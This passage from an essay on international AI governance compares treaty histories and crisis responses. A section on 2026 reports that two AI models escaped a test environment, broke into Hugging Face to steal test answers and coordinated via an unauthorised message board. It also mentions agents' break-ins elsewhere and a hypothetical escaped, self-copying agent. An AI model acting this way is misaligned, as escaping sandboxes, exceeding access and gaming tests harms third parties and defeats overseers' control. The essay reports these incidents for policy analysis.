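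But two and a half years is a short time to build trust, and there are other explanations. Several governments already wanted cuts in 1985, and accepted a framework because the European Community would not agree to more. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, points to costs. American producers had developed substitutes for the chemicals, which gave large firms such as DuPont a reason to lobby for international controls.

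Aviation is a better case of a mild function becoming compulsory. In 1996 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began checking how well states supervised their airlines. It visited only states that asked and kept the results confidential. ICAO's members then agreed to regular audits of every state, which began in 1999. The voluntary visits had probably shown governments that they could tolerate audits, and an audit of a civil aviation authority reveals few military secrets. Governments were also under pressure from the United States, which had been running its own assessments since 1992 and could restrict airlines from countries that failed.

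Negotiators who tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention could not keep them away from such secrets, although they had technical expertise to draw on. Government experts had studied 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and talks on a binding protocol had lasted more than six years when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that inspections would put national security and business secrets at risk without reliably catching cheats. Better methods might have met the objection about cheats, but greater familiarity with inspectors does not remove the fear of exposing secrets, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

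### Whether opponents can stop the growth

The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In *Unfinished Business*, Johnson (2009) saw new opportunities to bring the treaty into force, but this has not happened. Meanwhile, a Preparatory Commission that the signatories set up in November 1996 builds and runs the monitoring system (NTI, *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*). The system's stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests.

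The treaty also provides for on-site inspections if 30 members of its Executive Council approve. The council would have 51 members from different regions, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (2026). But the council can't be formed and inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force. Opponents have therefore blocked the most intrusive function for thirty years while allowing a milder one to operate.

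In climate policy, governments moved from reporting to binding emissions targets, then abandoned the binding targets. The 1992 framework convention asked rich countries to aim at limiting their emissions and to report their actions. In 1997, three years after the convention took effect, the Kyoto Protocol gave those countries binding targets. The United States refused to ratify the protocol, and Canada later withdrew. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. The milder duty to report remains and now covers nearly every country.

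Bodansky and Diringer suggest that the climate regime may have deepened too quickly, before its members trusted it. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test because its defenders could explain any failure the same way.

International bodies sometimes take on more intrusive functions despite opposition. In 1979, members of the convention on trade in endangered species created a standing committee, which later began recommending trade suspensions against states that persistently broke the rules. The treaty's text does not specifically provide for this, and no government had to ratify the change, so a reluctant legislature could not block it. AI safety institutes could also move from common methods to joint tests without ratification, but a right to inspect data centres would usually need new law.

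The table compares the five main cases.

| Case | Mild beginning | Later step | Change in what outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear tests | Seismic data exchange, 1976–1996 | Permanent monitoring network | More data, but no inspections yet |
| Ozone | Research and information, 1985 | Binding cuts from 1987 | Little, since states report their own figures |
| Aviation | Voluntary audits, 1996 | Compulsory audits, 1999 | Little, since auditors had made visits before |
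| Biological weapons | Yearly information exchange, 1987 | Protocol rejected in 2001 | None |
| Climate | Aims and reporting, 1992 | Binding targets, then national pledges | More reporting and review, but no inspectorate |

Where these arrangements became stronger, their rules mostly became more binding and more precise. The depth of access barely changed, and access accounts for much of the sovereignty cost of compute monitoring and model inspection. The IAEA is an important exception, but it gained its stronger powers in 1997 after discovering that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme.

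Growth by one step is also much more likely than growth through all five steps from scientific assessment to approval of training runs. If each step had an independent 70% chance of following from the one before (an invented figure), the chance of taking all five would be about 17%.

### A test on environmental treaties

Individual cases are easy to cherry-pick. *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design*, a 2000 paper by George Downs, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom, tested more broadly whether treaties that start small deepen more. Downs and his colleagues were sceptical of what they called the transformational approach, the idea that taking part in a soft, inclusive treaty gradually changes what states want.

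Downs had already reported results from the same line of research in 1998. He and his colleagues took 50 multilateral environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. They picked out two groups:

- Fourteen "transformational" agreements had begun with wide membership, soft duties, decisions by near-unanimity and no coercive enforcement.
- Seven "sequential" agreements had begun with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted other states later.

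They measured depth by how much states' behaviour had changed since each treaty was signed, using published accounts of its effects. The median sequential agreement was 53% deeper than the median transformational one, and nearly a third of the transformational agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The difference remained significant after they controlled for the number of members. Membership of the sequential agreements also grew by an average of 308%, to about four times its original size.

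This seriously challenges the idea of starting with something mild that everyone can accept. But the comparison rests on only 21 agreements, and Downs calls the measure of depth crude. States also choose how to design their treaties, and governments that are ready to change a lot may prefer a demanding one. Their readiness, rather than the design, could then explain the greater depth. All the agreements also concern the environment, and Downs warns that in security, a treaty without the reluctant states may achieve next to nothing. A strict AI agreement among American allies would have that weakness if China stayed out.

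A later study of a related question reached a similar conclusion. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, searched nearly 700 environmental treaties for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding. They found such goals in eight groups of related treaties, and a possible effect on policy in only two, European acid rain and ozone. Even in those two, the goals mostly encouraged states that were already willing. Supporters of gradual growth often cite the same two cases, which may therefore be exceptions. However, the study tested goals, not joint research or shared methods.

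### Objections and replies

Security interests may block inspection even when states know more, as the biological weapons protocol and the long delay before the test ban suggest. But knowledge can reduce two fears that rivals have. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot trust others to do the same, and better verification would address that. Governments also fear what else inspectors will learn, and technical work can reduce this fear if it lets inspectors see less. Downs notes that reconnaissance satellites did this in the Cold War by making some on-site inspections unnecessary. Joint research on privacy-preserving verification may therefore do more to enable intrusive functions than another general report.

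States may also refuse mild functions because they expect them to become more intrusive. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI while warning the UN not to regulate the technology. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010) says that uncertainty about future costs makes governments cautious, so they often sign treaties that require little more than they would do anyway.

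A common remedy is to let each state decide for itself when to go further. This is a good but incomplete safeguard, because optional commitments can later become compulsory. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 allowed governments to join without accepting its court's compulsory jurisdiction. The court had issued only nine judgments by 1970, but governments gradually came to trust it and accepted its authority one by one. In 1998 the members made the court's jurisdiction compulsory for everyone, so a government that had joined in the 1950s on the understanding that the court was optional would have been right to expect its authority to grow.

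The opposite worry is that less intrusive functions will replace more intrusive ones. Cihon, Maas and Kemp warn in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) that an ineffective central institution could become "a blockade against better efforts". They also note that negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote.

But a mild arrangement replaces a strong one only if states would otherwise have accepted the strong one, and the Senate was unlikely to approve binding climate targets. Exchanging information on biology also did not prevent negotiations on a protocol. Replacement is more likely when a government can cite a mild scheme as proof that it has done enough, or when the scheme rules out its own expansion. For example, President Trump's executive order on testing frontier models bars anyone from using its voluntary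 framework to create a compulsory licence.

### The direction since 2023

International work on AI has become more regular and more technical since the Bletchley summit. There are now two scientific assessments, and the safety institutes have moved on to testing agents. The institutes are moving quickly compared with the seismic group, which had written two reports but not yet run a trial three years after its creation.

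However, the institutes' joint exercises have not become more binding or intrusive, and the United States has participated less since 2024. A change of government was enough to weaken ties that officials had recently built.

Most of the more intrusive arrangements did not grow out of milder AI functions. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any of the safety institutes existed, and the EU's powers rest on seventy years of integration in other fields. That history gives some support to Haas, but not to the idea that mild AI functions lead to intrusive ones. The US–China incident channel came from talks between the two governments, and China has never belonged to the institutes' network. Britain and Canada, both members, have gone furthest in the expected direction by agreeing to exchange sensitive reports, but they will use the channels of an intelligence alliance far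 older than the network.

So far, less intrusive functions have led to other less intrusive ones. Three years is too short to rule out further growth, but there is no sign of it yet in compute monitoring or approval of training runs.

### What would settle it

The argument would gain support if states in the institutes' network gave one another a binding right to test unreleased models and similar states outside it did not. The support would be stronger if the negotiators used the network's methods and staff, and if no disaster had come first, because a disaster could explain the change by itself. Between rivals, the argument would also gain support if the United States and China agreed on a list of incidents they must report to each other, provided the list came out of their experts' work and not a trade bargain.

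The clearest evidence against the argument would be governments refusing a verification method they knew worked. Suppose American and Chinese engineers jointly tested a device that could verify a training run without revealing its contents, and both teams told their governments that it worked. If the governments still refused to install it, ignorance could not be the main obstacle. An intrusive agreement between states that had never cooperated in milder ways would also count against the argument, because it would show that states can skip the early stages.

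Any such test needs a deadline, because supporters of gradual growth can always answer a failure with "not yet". The seismic group took twenty years to help produce a monitoring system, and the physics of underground explosions didn't change in that time. But AI developers release new models every few months. If governments outside the EU have accepted no binding access to models or data centres by the early 2030s, gradual growth will probably have been too slow to matter for frontier AI, even if it would have worked eventually.

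## Whether a major AI crisis would change what states accept

Supporters of stronger oversight who find gradual growth too slow often expect a disaster to do the work instead. They think frightened governments would quickly sign what they had refused for years. Their argument has five premises:

1. A major AI crisis makes governments think that having no international oversight costs more than they had assumed.
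2. The perceived cost rises enough to outweigh the sovereignty cost of the oversight they now refuse.
3. The leading states blame missing international rules, and not bad domestic ones.
4. Somebody has a workable proposal ready.
5. The will to act lasts until governments sign.
6. So a major AI crisis would make states accept intrusive functions.

The premises about cost and time can be combined. Let B be what a government thinks a function is worth before the crisis, J the jump in that value straight afterwards, and V the function's sovereignty cost. If the jump halves every h years and signature takes T years, the government signs only if

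B + J × 2^(−T/h) > V

For a function that it would normally refuse, negotiators must therefore finish within

T < h × log₂(J / (V − B))

Suppose states normally accept a sovereignty cost of up to 5, a crisis raises that limit by 16, and the increase then halves every year (all three numbers are invented). Incident notification, with a cost of 8, would stay acceptable for about 2.4 years after the crisis, and a veto over training runs, with a cost of 13, for one year. Negotiators would therefore have the least time for the functions that are hardest to negotiate. Every indispensable state would also have to sign while it still finds the function acceptable, and the United States and China may not be equally frightened.

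### Four crises

| Crisis | An intrusive proposal | Time to agreement | What states delegated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | A ban on all nuclear tests, with on-site inspections | 8 months for a hotline, 9 for a partial ban | Nothing |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Binding international safety standards | 5 months for two conventions, 8 years for a third | Passing on warnings and coordinating help |
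| Iraq's hidden nuclear programme, 1991 | Access to sites that a state has not declared | 6 years | Short-notice inspection, in states that accept it |
| COVID-19, 2020 | A right for the WHO to investigate outbreaks at short notice | 5 years | Mainly coordination |

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to nuclear war. Few events could have made a lack of controls seem more dangerous. The two governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958 but could not agree on inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow two or three. They never agreed on a number. Instead they left underground tests out of the treaty, so that neither had to admit inspectors, and then finished the negotiations in Moscow in less than two weeks. The crisis probably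 helped them reach a binding agreement, but it did not get them to agree on even a handful of inspections.

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Other governments could do little about Soviet reactor design, but they could demand to be warned of future accidents. The IAEA had already published guidelines on reporting accidents and on emergency help, so experts needed less than four weeks that summer to turn them into two draft conventions. States adopted both on 26 September.

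The convention on early notification scores O3 P2 D1 A1 on the four-part scale, a total of 8 because access depth counts double. A state must promptly inform, directly or through the IAEA, other states that a serious radioactive release may affect, but the agency gets no right to investigate. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. Rules on how to run a reactor safely took much longer, coming in 1994 with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which relies on governments reviewing one another's reports.

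Iraq is the best case for the argument, because the shock there did lead to deeper access for inspectors. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mostly checked the nuclear material that a state had declared. Iraq had built a secret weapons programme alongside its declared one, partly at a site the inspectors regularly visited. They uncovered it after the Gulf War, and nobody could blame the failure on Iraqi domestic law. The Additional Protocol of 1997 lets inspectors visit undeclared places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental samples there.

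That took six years, far longer than the window in the invented example, but political support lasted, partly because the states pushing for the protocol had little to lose from it. The new inspections fell mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, and the American version of the protocol lets the United States exclude sites for national security. Each country also decides whether to accept the protocol, and more than 140 have. If a smaller country were caught hiding a dangerous training run, the United States and China might similarly agree on inspections for everyone else.

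COVID-19 killed far more people than the other three crises put together, but the resulting agreement delegated little. In May 2021 an independent panel proposed that WHO investigators get short-notice access to outbreak sites in every country. The agreement WHO members adopted in May 2025 does not include that right. It states that the WHO gains no authority to "direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" national laws or policies. Members also postponed the hardest dispute, over sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, to an annex they had to settle before anyone could sign.

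Enthusiasm for the agreement faded, and the sovereignty cost also rose. Lockdowns and vaccine rules made many voters suspicious of any outside body that might order more of them, so V went up along with J. An AI crisis could have the same effect if governments responded to a breach by shutting down services that millions of people rely on, because voters might then see an international power to halt AI as a threat.

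### The disasters that changed little

All four crises are on the list because an agreement followed. If 20 disasters occurred and four led to treaties, someone who traced the treaties back to their causes would find a disaster behind each one and might conclude that disasters produce treaties, even though 16 of the 20 produced none.

Other disasters did less to change what states accept. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Nine years later the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents, but only about 20 countries have ratified it.

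The fairest comparison is between Chernobyl and the Fukushima accident of 2011, because the same agency handled both. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety that would have required upgrades to existing reactors where reasonably achievable. Several nuclear states, including the United States and Russia, opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a non-binding declaration. A frightening accident and a finished text were not enough to get leading states to accept a binding change to how they ran their own plants.

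Some treaties that followed a crisis might also have come without one. Test-ban talks had been under way for four years when the Cuban missile crisis began. WHO members ordered a revision of the International Health Regulations in 1995, eight years before the SARS outbreak accelerated it. These examples suggest that crises speed up agreements officials have already prepared, but not that crises create them.

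### The breaches of 2026

AI agents gave governments a small shock in 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, two of the models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. One was already on the market and the other was an unreleased research model. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and called the police, days before OpenAI connected it with the tests. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

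Other breaches came to light over the following weeks, including the one at Australia's Medicare portal and break-ins by Anthropic's agents. The Center on International Cooperation notes that speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly in September, up from five statements four years earlier. Attention had clearly risen, but a government can mention AI in a speech without committing to anything.

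In its brief on the incident, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which a company or a national regulator could fix. It also warned that a local failure could spread across borders, and suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. Governments could cite the cybersecurity lapse to oppose international rules or the cross-border risk to support them.

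### What people asked for

The first large response came from the developers in late July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, because the world lacks them. They did not ask anyone to slow down. Their main fear was that AI systems would start designing their own successors faster than people could follow.

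Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would fall behind less careful rivals. The companies therefore wanted a neutral party to check that they were all following the same rules, which would require something like compute monitoring. But the signatories start from the premise that the tools do not exist, so nobody has a workable proposal ready for the most intrusive functions.

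They had other motives besides the breach. Concern was growing before most people had heard of the Hugging Face incident. In June, Anthropic had published research on how much of its own code AI was writing. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes a declaration from a conference in Rome on 16 July, which urged governments to prevent fully automated self-improvement in AI unless there are means to monitor and halt it.

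Governments followed in September. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, began telephoning other leaders after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned about the speed of development. If three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products, he argued, governments would have stepped in (NTB's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026)). On 21 September Norway and Finland launched a joint call, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It has three parts:

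- Companies should accept mandatory testing before deployment, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses certain levels of ability.

Leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission first signed the call, and a 21st country joined within a day. Signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. More countries signed later, taking the total past 30. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, points out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed at that stage. Few of the first signatories host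 a frontier developer, so most were asking for access to other countries' models.

### The Security Council meeting

France raised the same questions with the great powers on 23 September, when its foreign minister chaired the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

The governments disagreed about what the risks justified:

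- France argued that AI spreads expertise useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, so the risk belongs before the Council. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age.
- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the companies themselves had admitted they could not be left to prevent a disaster.
- The American representative, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with a new global structure. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, he wanted governments to build their own expertise and share good practice.
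- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also insisted that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, and warned against cliques and "digital hegemony", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

China does not oppose oversight as long as it comes through the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). This position commits China to very little, although it sounds more accommodating than the American one. China can easily endorse a UN framework while the United States is certain to reject one, and Fu Cong's remarks, as reported, did not offer inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

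The company heads went further than the two leading powers. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out their requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted fast incident reporting and common standards for measuring what models can do. Amodei wanted both, plus a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons and a system that lets states verify one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested making companies share full records of their agents' actions, which would give much deeper access than an ordinary incident report. Notification came up in almost every request, including Yoshua Bengio's.

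The American position can be roughly compared before and after the breaches. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to control AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. On 25 June 2026, before the breaches became public, a State Department official again dismissed a global framework and recommended "innovation sovereignty" instead (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). That September, after the breaches, President Trump and Kratsios said much the same. The breaches did not change American policy on global bodies, though they may have changed it in other areas.

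### What governments agreed to

The US government did accept two milder responses. The first was the incident channel with China, agreed the day after the Council meeting. The breaches may have influenced its subject, but the two presidents had already decided in May to start a dialogue on AI.

The second was national. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments for AI companies. It is between the companies and the US government and gives no authority to any foreign government or international body, so its sovereignty cost is zero.

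Besides covering common evaluation methods, the Paris declaration of November commits its signatories to share information and give early warning of serious incidents, according to the text on the Dutch government's website. They promised only to explore whether an international mechanism for this would help. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). That criticism is fair, because the text has no deadline and no way to check compliance.

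Britain has the most ambitious timetable. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that AI would be at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reports, in Danish, that he wants common principles and standards that would secure "transparency and access". On 30 November he read a parliamentary committee a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

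The planned Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Despite pressure from Parliament, Burnham is seeking the agreement before he introduces a dedicated AI law at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Britain therefore fits the premise about blame better than the United States does.

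The wait before the leaders meet works against the plan. Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026) reports that they will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. That is 16 months after the Hugging Face incident, and if the jump in concern halves every year, about 40% of it will be left by then. Burnham has conceded that it will not be easy to find controls that both the United States and China accept. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying reporting by Politico, also lists pressure from technology companies and internal disagreements as obstacles.

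The table scores what states had accepted by early December, whatever the authors of each response had hoped for.

| Response | Most intrusive request | What states accepted | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' statement, July | Tools for slowing frontier development | Nothing | 0 |
| September call | An institution that enables verification | To explore the idea | 0 |
| Security Council meeting | Licensing of frontier AI, from Bengio | Nothing | 0 |
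| US–China channel | Incident notification | A channel, with no duty to use it | 0 |
| White House accord | Voluntary commitments from companies | National commitments only | 0 |
| Paris declaration | Common evaluation, incident sharing | A political promise to do both | 2 |
| Manchester Compact | Independent safety checks | Nothing yet | 0 |

The Paris declaration scores 2, with one point for obligation and one for precision. The Manchester Compact would probably score the same if G20 leaders adopted it as a political declaration.

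### Too small a shock, or the usual result

Someone who believes that crises change what states accept can answer that the 2026 breaches prove nothing. They killed nobody, Hugging Face contained the intrusion by itself, and the Australian government judged the damage at Medicare to be minor. J in the formula was therefore small, so even a correct theory would predict no intrusive agreement. This objection is right as far as it goes, because small incidents are weak evidence of how states would respond to a major crisis.

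On another reading, 2026 followed the usual pattern on a small scale. After a shock, governments agree to warn one another, then tighten their rules at home. The Cuban missile crisis led to a hotline, and Chernobyl led to a duty to notify other countries of nuclear accidents. The 2026 breaches led to a US–China channel, promises to share incident reports and a national accord. Officials also used existing powers, as when the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic under a law that predates the incidents.

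The readings lead to different predictions about a larger crisis, such as an escaped agent disabling hospitals in a dozen countries and causing hundreds of deaths. If the breaches of 2026 were too small to change what states accept, we would expect governments to accept inspections of models and data centres after the larger crisis, and perhaps even a veto over training runs. If the breaches showed the usual pattern, the United States and China would make it mandatory to use their channel, with triggers and a deadline, and each would impose stricter rules on its own companies while keeping foreign inspectors out.

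The historical cases favour the second prediction. A near nuclear war, a burning reactor and a pandemic did not persuade leading states to open sensitive sites to new inspectors, and the one crisis that deepened access placed most of the burden on other states. Four cases are too few for much confidence, however, and an AI crisis could differ in that the threat might continue during negotiations. The Chernobyl fire had been out for months when the conventions were signed, whereas an AI system that had escaped its developer might still be running and copying itself while diplomats talked. A continuing threat could sustain the will to act for longer, and governments might need access to each other's data centres to stop it. But COVID-19 was also a continuing threat, and governments still closed borders and competed for vaccines.

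### A crisis that deepens rivalry

A crisis can also make states less willing to cooperate. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane two weeks before a summit in Paris, where the leaders had hoped to make progress on a test ban. The summit collapsed. The Cuban missile crisis two years later was far more dangerous, yet it brought the same governments closer to agreement, probably in part because it left both leaders afraid of war, whereas in 1960 one side had caught the other spying.

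Coe and Vaynman's model explains why the second kind of shock is so harmful. In the earlier example, A needed a 70% chance of catching B, and B could safely allow only enough access for a 50% chance. Suppose a Chinese model then cripples an American power grid. The United States now trusts China less and wants a 90% chance. China expects retaliation, fears that inspectors will pick out targets, and allows only enough access for a 30% chance. Both governments have more reason to want a deal, but the gap between what one wants and the other will allow has tripled, from 20 percentage points to 60.

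Even allies can react this way. In June 2026, the US government disrupted other countries' supply of AI by cutting off foreign access to two Anthropic models. Aerdts (2026), the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, confirmed to parliament that users had lost a frontier model solely because of an American decision, in which Europe had no say. *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026), from the European AI Forum, a lobby group, demanded a summit on AI sovereignty and more European technology to reduce dependence on a foreign power. A country that builds its own frontier models for that reason will have more to hide from inspectors.

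The kind of AI crisis may be unclear at first, because an agent that escaped from a laboratory by accident and one that a government sent can leave much the same traces in a victim's network. Prompt, credible notice could settle the question, but Hugging Face found its intruders before anyone had warned it.
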